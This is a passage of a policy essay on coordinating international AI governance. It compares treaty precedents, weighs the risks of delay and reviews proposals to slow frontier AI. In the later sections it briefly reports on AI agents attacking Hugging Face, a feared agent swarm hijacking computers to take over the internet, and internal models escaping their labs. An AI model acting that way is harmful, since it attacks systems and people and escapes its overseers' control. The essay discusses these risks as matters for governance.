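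Having many bodies also lets governments and companies choose the most lenient one. A government that dislikes a proposal at the OECD can take the subject to the G20 or start its own group, as Washington and Beijing have both done. In the example, the developer would be tempted to book its test with the least demanding institute. Accreditation would help, especially if institutes occasionally repeated one another's tests and stopped accepting results from any that was too lenient. But the members would have to be willing to expel a friendly government's institute, and scholars of climate policy have found that overlapping bodies do not always hold one another to a high standard.

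A different difficulty for small states is that they cannot send experts to every meeting. Kenya is the only African member of the testing network, so Zambia, for example, could use the network's published results but would have no vote on its methods. Stauffacher wants donors to pay for officials and researchers from developing countries to take part in the UN process and in standards bodies. A regional group such as the African Union could also send one team on behalf of many members. These measures would help, but a three-person ministry would still find it easier to follow a single roadmap with one calendar.

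### Experiments, blocked bodies and speed

Supporters of many bodies reply that nobody yet knows which rules work. *From dialogue to delivery* (Russo, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore builds on existing laws, adds voluntary guidance and testing tools, and revises its approach as it learns. If that approach fails, others can avoid the mistake, whereas an error in a global rule would affect everyone at once. Other countries can learn from Singapore only if it reports its results in a form they can compare, so experiments in national law make common reporting more important. Officials from Southeast Asia told the OECD that they wanted help choosing priorities and sequencing their measures. They were asking about national plans, which they can draw up without waiting for a global one.

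Resilience is a better argument for using many bodies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) records that the testing network's third joint exercise went ahead in July 2025 without the United States. The other members could carry on because the work did not depend on one government. That December the American institute hosted them in San Diego, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses it, says it will continue to advocate for American interests in the network. The members dropped "safety" from the network's name at that meeting, possibly as a concession to stay together, though the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

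Lawsuits left Africa's internet address registry without a working board from 2022 to 2025. The other four regional registries were unaffected and the internet kept running, but African networks were harmed because they normally have to get their addresses from their own region's registry. A distributed system can therefore survive the failure of one body while the people who depend on that body suffer.

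Having several bodies also protects against capture only if they are independent of one another. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members have close ties to the AI industry and to charities linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. His example is a METR board member who had earlier been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Shared funders and staff do not prove that the evaluators' findings are biased, but a regulator who wants a second opinion should check who funds the evaluator providing it.

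In reply, Kerry and colleagues emphasise speed, comparing many centres of effort to computers that work on parts of a problem in parallel. The record so far is mixed. The testing network began in November 2024 and took 20 months to produce its first guidance, on the easiest kind of test. That is slow compared with AI development, and it makes the 24-month roadmap, with its six annexes, look much too optimistic.

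### Four letters in four months

*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters published between July and October 2026 by people who wanted more oversight of AI. Two are *Pacing the Frontier* and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. Another, *Trust Needs Evidence*, is by researchers at Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations. The fourth, *Centering human rights in AI governance*, is from MAP-AI, a project led jointly by the Global Network Initiative and a research centre in Delhi.

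| Letter | Published | Signatures by November | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | US support for international tools to slow automated AI development |
| *Minimum Conditions* | September | More than 200, mostly researchers, campaigners and evaluators | Independent evaluators inside every frontier company |
| *Trust Needs Evidence* | October | 141, from universities, civil society, companies and governments | Principles for independent evaluation |
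| *Centering Human Rights* | October | 84, mostly from the global South | AI rules based on international human rights law |

All four groups were responding to the pace of AI development and wanted independent oversight, and three also called for shared standards. But they organised separately, and Pielemeier says relatively few people signed more than one letter. He sees this as a serious lack of coordination. He directs the Global Network Initiative, so he is not a neutral judge, but he is open about that.

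The small overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Only employees of frontier companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, which has about three-quarters of all the signatures, while the human rights letter came from a project that works mainly with people in the global South. There is also a link between the employees' letter and the evaluators' letter through Page Hedley, who signed the latter and runs Guidelight, a non-profit that helped with the former.

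The differences in priorities matter more. The employees worry that automated research could accelerate AI beyond human control. MAP-AI says such concerns should not draw attention away from harms people already suffer, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of data workers. It also says urgency should not be a reason to exclude the people harmed from the process. A government that received both letters would still have to decide which problem to address first.

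The companies have not agreed on what to ask for either. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and finds a variety of proposals without clear rules.

MAP-AI's signatories come closest to endorsing coordination through many bodies. They prefer an "ecosystem" of connected initiatives to a comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator. But they also want the UN to build consensus on a baseline set of issues and coordinate work across the processes, and they want the AI summits to hold participants to their promises. This plan is less than a roadmap, but somebody would still have to choose the baseline issues.

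Evaluation is where a little coordination would help most. Two groups published separate principles for independent evaluators within weeks of each other, while the government institutes were developing their own guidance. Several drafts can be useful while people are still learning, but a regulator in Nairobi, for example, eventually needs a single list of principles to put in a contract. The groups could agree on that list without first settling how the rest of AI policy fits together.

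## What past agreements show about sequence

Both sides of the argument over a shared plan appeal to history. Camelli and de Mooij write that complex fields such as climate change, migration and pandemic preparedness "advanced only when" governments joined scattered initiatives in a single framework with annexes. GCSP makes nearly the opposite claim, that states "almost never begin by negotiating a comprehensive governance regime" for a new technology. It says they start by reducing a few specific risks, and the larger structure grows from there. Which account is right affects whether the UN should start on a roadmap now or officials should first agree on something like incident reports and leave the structure for later.

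### The evidence behind the two claims

Camelli and de Mooij support their claim with one endnote linking to web pages about the Paris Agreement on climate change, the 2018 migration compact and the 2025 Pandemic Agreement. None of these is a working framework with annexes. The Paris Agreement has no annexes. The migration compact is non-binding, and the United States left the talks a year before the UN adopted it. Governments have not finished writing the Pandemic Agreement's annex.

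GCSP names civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance as its examples, but gives no details. Aviation is a poor choice for GCSP and would have suited Camelli and de Mooij much better. In 1919, when commercial flying had barely begun, governments signed a general convention with technical annexes. They replaced it in 1944 with the Chicago Convention, which created a permanent organisation and now has 19 annexes, covering subjects from pilots' licences to accident investigation. However, the Chicago negotiators could not agree on routes and fares, and left those to deals between pairs of countries.

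Disease surveillance fits GCSP's claim better. In 1851 a conference in Paris drafted rules on cholera, plague and yellow fever, but very few governments ratified them. The first agreement to take effect came in 1892 and covered only cholera on ships using the Suez Canal. Later conventions added other diseases and routes.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The UN Environment Programme opened treaty talks in 1982, and two groups of countries each proposed the rule that would cost them least. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in most spray cans, which several of them had already done. The European Community, which had plenty of spare production capacity, preferred a cap on capacity.

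The negotiators could not agree on limits, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained none. It committed governments to conduct research and exchange information, and an accompanying resolution asked them to negotiate a protocol by 1987. The order was planned, but only because the negotiators had failed to settle the convention and the protocol together. In May 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

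The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, gave developing countries ten more years, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Its members could tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, without asking every parliament to ratify the change. They did so repeatedly, agreeing in 1990 to end the use of CFCs by 2000 and in 1992 to move the date for rich countries to 1996.

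The United States and the European Community, which produced most of the world's CFCs, took part in the Montreal Protocol from the start. China and India joined only after the members created a fund in 1990 to help poorer countries pay to comply. Every UN member has since ratified the protocol, and scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

The treaty's design deserves some of the credit, but the available substitutes helped a great deal. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) points out that they were often cheaper than the chemicals they replaced. People had initially expected the problem to be very hard. Regulation encouraged companies to look for alternatives, which then made a strict, universal treaty affordable.

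### Climate change

The governments that negotiated the 1992 climate convention copied the ozone model. They began with a framework that had no binding targets, partly because the United States refused to accept any, and left the cuts to a later protocol. In 1995 the members decided in Berlin that only rich countries would take on new commitments in the next round. The US Senate rejected that sequence in July 1997, voting 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries.

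The Kyoto Protocol, adopted five months later, exempted them anyway. It required industrialised countries to cut emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States signed but never ratified it, and China had no target. Keohane and Victor call the protocol's practical effect "narrow, thin and ultimately symbolic".

The list of countries with duties dated from 1992 and was very hard to change. Kazakhstan tried for more than a decade to join it so that it could trade emission permits, but Keohane and Victor report that the procedures kept it out. Meanwhile, China overtook the United States as the largest emitter. *Multipolarity and the new world disorder* (Roberts, 2011) describes how much the balance of power had shifted by the 2009 Copenhagen conference, when Washington was anxious about its decline relative to China and the developing countries' bloc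 was breaking up. A plan that assigns duties to named countries can therefore go out of date even if the science behind it remains correct.

The Copenhagen summit failed to produce a binding successor to Kyoto. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead let each country set its own target and asked it to submit a new one every five years. The United States and China had announced their targets together a year earlier, so this time both took part from the start. The United States has since left, rejoined and, in January 2026, left again. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 per cent above their 1990 level. They would probably be higher without the agreements, but cheap solar panels and batteries have also done much to limit them since Paris.

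### Pandemics

Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, proposed a pandemic treaty in 2020, and the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) opened talks at the end of 2021. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024. The hardest subject was a bargain in which countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and companies that use them would provide vaccines, medicines or money in return. Negotiators moved the details of this bargain to an annex, and the World Health Assembly adopted the rest of the treaty on 20 May 2025.

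The agreement does not bind any country yet, although WHO describes it as legally binding. Countries cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect. The annex was due in May 2026, but that month the Assembly gave negotiators another year.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two models that still divide negotiators. African governments want countries to keep control of their samples and raw data, and want users to accept binding obligations early. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases through shared rules and give different users different kinds of access. More than 80 states have proposed standard contracts for companies, while the EU and other industrialised countries warn that obligations at the earliest stage of research could slow it down. Both models include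 a laboratory network coordinated by WHO and some form of binding contract, so the two sides are closer than they were.

The September 2026 session ended without consensus. Some delegations agreed that there was no reason to rush when the stakes were so high, according to Ramakrishnan (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, governments repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The WHO will elect a new leader that month, and delegates were already discussing the election in the corridors (Patnaik, *Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO*, 2026).

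The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the talks in January 2025 and WHO a year later. China has stayed in the talks and belongs to a group of mostly developing countries that wants stronger guarantees of fairness.

Negotiators had not planned to leave the annex for later. Doing so let WHO announce a treaty in 2025, but nobody can sign it without the annex, so any group that dislikes the draft can hold up the whole agreement by waiting. Poorer countries have a good reason to insist on linking the two. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected companies to turn them into vaccines it could not afford. Four years later governments agreed on a separate arrangement for influenza, under which manufacturers sign contracts with WHO. That narrower arrangement works today, but the general agreement is still on hold.

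### Nuclear weapons

*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) cites nuclear weapons as a global risk that governments have managed before. The first attempt to control them was comprehensive. In June 1946 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from mining onward. It would inspect every country, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

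Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons, and then agree on controls. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so perhaps no order of steps would have satisfied him. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

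Nobody planned the sequence of early nuclear agreements. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an agency for peaceful nuclear energy in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 with modest inspection powers. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the United States and the Soviet Union into smaller agreements. They set up a hotline in June 1963, and that August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The treaty largely ended radioactive fallout from their tests, but the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

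The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 grew out of a proposal that Ireland, a middle power, made at the UN in 1958. The General Assembly endorsed the idea in 1961, but it became a treaty only after the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967. Besides the bargain over peaceful technology that Stauffacher wants to copy, the treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections and commits its members to talks on disarmament. France and China did not join until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel never have. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though President John Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s.

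### How the claims fare

| Case | Was the order planned? | Were the leading powers in from the start? | "Only a single framework" | "Narrow steps first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, after a failure to agree on everything at once | The main producers were; China and India joined later | Partly true, though the framework had no limits | Partly true, since the first cuts were limited |
| Climate | Yes, until Copenhagen | The United States left Kyoto, and China had no target under it | The framework did not bring deep cuts | False, since governments began with a broad convention |
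| Pandemics | The treaty was; the delayed annex was not | The United States left before the end | Too early to judge | True of cholera and influenza |
| Nuclear weapons | No, after 1946 | The superpowers were; France and China were not | False | True of what worked, but not of what governments tried first |

Both claims are too strong. Nuclear policy advanced through separate treaties with different members, so coordination does not always require a single framework. But governments have often started by negotiating comprehensive agreements, including on nuclear technology, the technology most often compared with AI. GCSP could better defend the claim that such attempts tend to fail when rivals do not trust one another.

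The comparison between ozone and climate is the most useful because governments used the same sequence for both and got very different results, so the difference must have come mainly from factors other than sequence. CFCs came from a few dozen factories and had substitutes, while fossil fuels powered the economy and for a long time had no cheap replacement. Members of the Montreal Protocol could also tighten it by a vote, whereas the climate convention went for years without a voting procedure because oil exporters refused to agree to one.

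### Two forums for international tax

International tax is a current test of what happens when two organisations compete to set the agenda. For decades the OECD drafted most of the rules on how countries share the right to tax multinational companies. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed an OECD plan with two parts. The first would have moved some taxing rights to the countries where the largest companies have their customers. It needed a treaty that the United States had to ratify, and it stalled. The second, a minimum tax of 15 per cent, went ahead in many countries, but in January 2026 the participants agreed to exempt American companies from its main provisions.

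African governments took the subject to the UN, where each country has one vote. In 2023 the General Assembly voted 125–48 to begin work on a tax convention, with most rich countries against. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. Eurodad, a network of campaign groups that supports the convention, reports in *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) that negotiators have drafts of three binding agreements (a framework convention and two protocols) and about a year until their deadline.

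The change of forum changed which issues came first. One of the protocols deals with taxing cross-border services, an issue that matters most to countries that import them and is close to the part of the OECD plan that failed. The change also made the forum itself a subject of negotiation. In August delegates moved on to line-by-line drafting, but according to Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026), they left open both the central dispute over taxing rights and the question of the OECD's authority. Negotiators published a revised draft on 16 November for a session in Nairobi that runs until 10 December. The draft meets some of the governments' demands but leaves several of the most important questions unresolved, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*.

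A rival forum can therefore bring back a subject that powerful countries have let drop, but it cannot make those countries take part. An importing country can still tax a foreign company's sales on its own territory, just as it could refuse to buy an untested AI model, but the United States may impose tariffs in return. The tax talks are also the closest test of the method Camelli and de Mooij propose, because negotiators are writing the framework and its protocols at the same time. The result is due in late 2027, around when the UN reviews the Global Dialogue.

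### The case for loosely linked bodies

Keohane and Victor, two American political scientists, wrote their paper just after the Copenhagen climate summit. It is still the best-known argument that a set of loosely linked bodies can do better than one treaty. They expect a single comprehensive system only where all the most powerful countries want roughly the same thing across a whole subject. Those countries wanted different things on climate change, which was also several problems, such as limiting emissions, paying poorer countries to adapt and funding research. Countries had also become interested at different times and built institutions they were reluctant to give up.

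They argue that a single treaty can become a monopoly that is very hard to reform. The Kyoto Protocol let companies in rich countries earn credits by paying for emissions cuts in poorer ones. Studies suggested that two-thirds or more of those credits did not represent real reductions, yet the system was very difficult to change because so many governments had a say and many wanted a larger supply of credits. With several systems, buyers could compare the quality of credits and governments could learn from one another's mistakes. Smaller groups could also act on issues that the full membership would not take up. In 2009, for example, the G20 agreed to reduce fossil fuel subsidies.

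As one example, they noted that governments frustrated with the climate talks were considering using the Montreal Protocol against warming gases. In 2016 its members did so, agreeing to phase down a family of refrigerants that do little harm to the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. The protocol was an existing body with working rules, and through it governments achieved something they had not achieved through the climate convention.

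Keohane and Victor accept that a comprehensive treaty would probably be better if governments could get one that was legitimate, adaptable and effective, but they argue that people should compare loose arrangements with treaties that could really exist. They also say a good arrangement should be coherent, accountable to outsiders, effective, clear, durable and up to date with the science. They judged that the climate arrangements of 1997–2008 did not do well on any of these six tests. Their paper therefore gives a reason to expect that many bodies could outperform one, but it is much weaker evidence that they had done so.

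The best reply comes from *The Empire's New Clothes*, in which Benvenisti and Downs argue that fragmentation mostly helps strong states. These states can split a subject into narrow agreements, negotiate at one-off meetings, give permanent staff little power, and move to another forum when one stops suiting them. Weaker countries then find it harder to trade support on one subject for concessions on another. In the tax dispute, weaker countries changed forums too, but they needed a universal body in which they had a majority.

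Biermann et al. (2009) offer a way to reconcile the two views. They distinguish arrangements whose parts support one another from those whose parts conflict, and argue that moderate fragmentation has both benefits and drawbacks, while high fragmentation probably makes the overall system less effective. AI governance includes both kinds of arrangement. The government testing institutes, the OECD and the standards bodies can use one another's work, while Pax Silica and WAICO compete for members, and Washington has threatened to make countries choose between them. The argument for loosely linked bodies applies to the first group but offers little reassurance about the second.

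### What carries over to AI

Four cases, or seven with aviation, cholera and tax, are too few to establish a rule about sequence. People also remember signed treaties better than failed proposals, which makes almost any method look more successful than it was. The cases can refute a claim containing "only" or "almost never", but they are less useful for predicting what will work for AI, where the incentives are different.

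Chemical companies that stopped making CFCs could sell the replacement, but an AI developer that delays a powerful model has nothing comparable to sell instead. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the earth by reflecting sunlight, may be a closer match for AI than the ozone case. Keohane and Victor observe that the usual difficulty with climate change is getting enough countries to act, whereas with geoengineering it is stopping one or a few from acting alone. Limits on frontier AI face the same difficulty as geoengineering, which is why they depend so heavily on the United States and China.

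Compliance is also harder to check for AI. By 1963 governments could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away, and they banned the kinds of test they could detect. They could also count the factories that made CFCs. Outsiders may notice a large data centre, but they cannot tell which model it is training or what that model can do. The nuclear record suggests that governments will first agree on what they can already observe, which supports MIRI's early start on verification research.

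AI also changes faster than CFCs, which were the same chemicals in 1995 as in 1985, so AI thresholds quickly become outdated. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust limits by a vote, and that power would be more useful for AI than it was for ozone. It would also be harder to obtain, because the United States and China would more easily accept a body in which each has a veto.

The closest precedent for the least ambitious AI proposal, a duty to report incidents, is in nuclear safety. GCSP writes that the nuclear industry adopted prompt reporting without waiting for treaties. Reporting between countries, however, did wait for a treaty. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, Soviet officials did not warn neighbouring countries, and staff at a Swedish power station raised the alarm after instruments there detected the radiation. Five months later, governments including the Soviet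 Union adopted a convention that requires a country to notify any others that a nuclear accident might affect. They could act quickly because the subject was narrow and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed for 29 years, could pass on the warnings. An AI convention would have no equivalent of the Swedish radiation detectors, so a government whose hospital network fails may never learn that a foreign company's AI agent caused the failure unless somebody inside the company reports it.

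## Whether delay is itself a risk

Governments adopted the nuclear notification convention five months after Chernobyl, which was quick for a treaty but too late to help with that accident. Many people who want a shared plan for AI say that governments must act before a disaster this time. Some worry that people will get hurt while there are no rules. Others fear that a few companies will become impossible to dislodge, that national rules will diverge, or that humans will lose the chance to influence the technology at all.

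### Four warnings about delay

The argument about harm comes from campaigners such as the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, asked in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) how many people would have to get hurt before governments did their job. He wants every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt the most dangerous work and exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A country can do most of this without a treaty. A government that waited for a global roadmap before passing its own law would add to the delay Aguirre complains about.

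Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that American and Chinese platforms could become too entrenched to replace while Europe spends years debating an AI initiative. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, while the EU and its members are offering up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven large computing centres. Dependence has already caused trouble. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Brookings recommends joint investment and public purchasing. A common testing framework would do little to reduce dependence, and might increase it if only the largest companies could afford the tests.

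Camelli and de Mooij are the main source of the argument that national rules become harder to reconcile the longer they develop separately. Membership of rival coalitions may become fixed faster than law does. Countries can reconcile different laws through shared tests, for example, but a country that has to leave one group to stay in another loses the benefits of the group it leaves. A draft State Department letter on Pax Silica, which nobody has confirmed Washington sent, objects to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings points out that the letter never names China, and this wording could also describe a joint project by Japan, South Korea and Europe.

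In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that the time to influence AI was running out. He wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Counted from September 2026, that period runs from March to September 2027. The second Global Dialogue falls in the middle of it, and the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact can begin only at the end.

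Amodei gives no calculation for those dates, and he sells the technology he is warning about. He can also see unreleased models that most governments cannot. If he is even roughly right, his warning is the most serious of the four, because a later agreement could compensate victims, fund competitors or reconcile laws, but might not let people regain control of AI systems.

### A two-year negotiation

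Camelli and de Mooij's roadmap is a useful test because it has a definite length of 24 months. If it began in January 2026, the General Assembly would receive the final text in January 2028.

Suppose also that negotiators had chosen a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations at the start. In December 2025 Ho et al. estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so the computing power needed for a given ability falls sixfold. After two years it would have fallen 36-fold:

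10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴

By January 2028, a developer could therefore match the original model with less than 3 per cent of the computing power, and the rule would not apply. Negotiators could reduce the problem by leaving the number blank until the last six months of talks. The equivalent figure would then have fallen only to about 4 × 10²⁵ by the time they finished. It would keep falling afterwards, so they would also need a quick way to change the number in the rule.

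A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already be too high. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer operations than this to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models had typically been too high, so a regulator relying on them would have thought the rule covered more models than it did. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Governments therefore have reason to keep track of large data centres, even if the size of a single training run is a poor guide to danger.

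Open-weight models also limit how long the talks can safely take. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. If a closed model showed a dangerous hacking skill in the first month of the talks, people could probably download a model with the same skill by the eighth. The talks would still have 16 months to go, and a duty on the original developer would no longer be enough.

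Forecasts of automated research are less certain, but they also suggest that delay is risky. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The roadmap's final text would not be ready by then. If governments waited for the Assembly's review to authorise the negotiations, the 24 months would end in September 2029 at the earliest. One reason for caution about the forecast is that the forecasters expected a later date until recently. Another is a test that Epoch AI reported in October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. One achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and the other 2 per cent. A treaty timetable should not be built around one predicted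 year, but it is too risky to adopt a plan that works only if progress is slow.

Some arrangements would not become outdated in this way. A channel for reporting incidents is useful whichever model causes the incident, as long as officials occasionally update the list of what to report. A right of access for evaluators applies to whatever the company is building at the time. *An update on independent evaluators* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees. They can look at new training methods as the company adopts them, without anyone renegotiating a number. Whistleblower protection has the same advantage. Governments could agree on these arrangements early and leave the measurements until the end.

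### When waiting pays

Amodei gives one good reason to wait. He thinks it made little sense to pause AI in 2023, as an open letter had proposed, because nobody could have used the extra time well. That year's models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people significantly, so slowing down to study those risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Detailed rules written then would probably also have been based on models too limited to reveal the risks of later ones.

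Early mistakes can also last. The climate convention's list of countries with duties was out of date within a few years, and governments found it very hard to change. Haste also hurts small states, because a ministry with three officials needs time to read a draft and consult the people it affects. It favors governments that have lawyers and a text already prepared. MAP-AI's signatories similarly complained about urgency being used as an excuse for exclusion.

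Whether to wait depends on how these benefits compare with the harm in the meantime. Waiting pays only if

*p* × *L* > *H*

where *p* is the chance that waiting improves the decision, *L* is the loss avoided if it does, and *H* is the harm that the rule would have prevented during the wait.

In an example with illustrative figures, a rule's mistakes would cause 100 units of harm if governments adopted it today. Without the rule, the harm is 5 units in the first six months and doubles every six months after that. Researchers learn a lot at first and then less.

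| Wait | Chance of a better decision (*p*) | Loss avoided on average (*p* × 100) | Harm meanwhile (*H*) | Net gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20% | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 12 months | 35% | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| 18 months | 45% | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| 24 months | 50% | 50 | 75 | −25 |

On these figures, waiting a year is best, and waiting two years is worse than adopting the flawed rule at once. Much of the dispute over delay is about how fast the harm will grow. If it stayed at 5 units every six months, a 24-month wait would cause only 20 units of harm. Waiting 18 or 24 months would then be equally good, with a net gain of 30, and both would be better than the shorter waits.

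The size of *L* depends on how easily governments can correct a rule after adopting it. If they could fix most mistakes later, so that *L* was 40 instead of 100, waiting six months would gain only 3 units and waiting a year would lose 1. This is a strong reason to make rules easy to amend. The value of waiting also depends on the proposal. A poor incident form is easy to replace, so waiting for a better one would gain almost nothing. A threshold deserves more care if either of two governments can veto changes to it, because it is much harder to correct.

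*H* includes only harm that the rule would have prevented. A limit on frontier training that the United States and China ignored would prevent very little harm, so adopting it a year later would do very little harm. Advocates of urgency should count only the harm that a treaty with the likely members would prevent, but they sometimes count all the harm AI might do in the next two years.

### Waiting for a crisis

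Some governments may wait because they have no choice. In March 2026 Chatham House argued that rapid progress on global AI governance might become possible only when the harm from inaction had become too great to ignore. It said that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home if it wants to, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Other governments lack the money to check the companies independently. Britain set aside £100 million over two years for its AI Safety Institute, which is less than a major laboratory spends in a week.

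A crisis can ease such a deadlock because it gives a few officials unusual authority and makes objections harder to sustain. After the banking collapse of 2008, governments turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules. Chatham House also studied the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. In both cases, people mostly had to work with the institutions and contacts they already had.

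A study of three crises cannot show how often governments reform without one. The ozone treaties still fit the argument fairly well, because governments agreed on limits only after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

The events of 2026 only partly fit Chatham House's view. The attack on Hugging Face sped up some easy steps even though it did not damage the world economy. It did not lead to a binding limit, which is roughly what Chatham House would have predicted.

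The next crisis may not help coordination either. Chatham House finds that the prospects are best after a shock that affects all the major powers in a similar way, and the banking collapse also had causes that officials understood. An attack by an AI agent might hit only one country, and cooperation could become harder if that country's government suspected a rival of ordering it. It is also unsafe to count on learning from the first disaster if that disaster is an irreversible loss of control.

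Still, the argument supports preparing something now. Chatham House recommends drafting treaty texts in advance for governments to use when needed, and setting up testing institutes with legal powers that come into force when defined conditions are met. It also recommends back-channels between officials and between experts. It says drafters could leave enforcement, burden-sharing and the limits of sovereignty until governments came to approve a text. That would make drafting easier, but negotiations would later stall on those issues, as the pandemic negotiators found when they put off their annex. A draft with alternative clauses on each issue would be more useful, since ministers in a crisis could at least choose between worked-out options.

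Small states have the most to gain from taking part early. Poorer countries that suffered from the 2008 crisis had little influence over the reforms, and Chatham House says countries left out of the negotiations had rules imposed on them. The Global Dialogue cannot negotiate a treaty, but its members could discuss draft crisis texts while there is time to read them. This is a case for preparing a set of agreements, which is much less than a roadmap for all of AI policy.

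### Slowing AI so that rules can catch up

If governments cannot move faster, the alternative is for AI developers to move more slowly. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to slow or temporarily pause the development of new frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed (Willison, 2026).

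The letter asks for US help in developing the tools that a slowdown would need, but does not yet ask anyone to slow down. AISN's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, explains that each company and country would need a way to verify that the others were slowing down too. These tools take time to develop, so helping now makes sense even for a government unsure whether it will ever want to use them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also discussed a "need" to slow AI.

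Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September. He wants companies to keep training models, but to take enough time to make each one safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
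3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says the steps need not come strictly one after another. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

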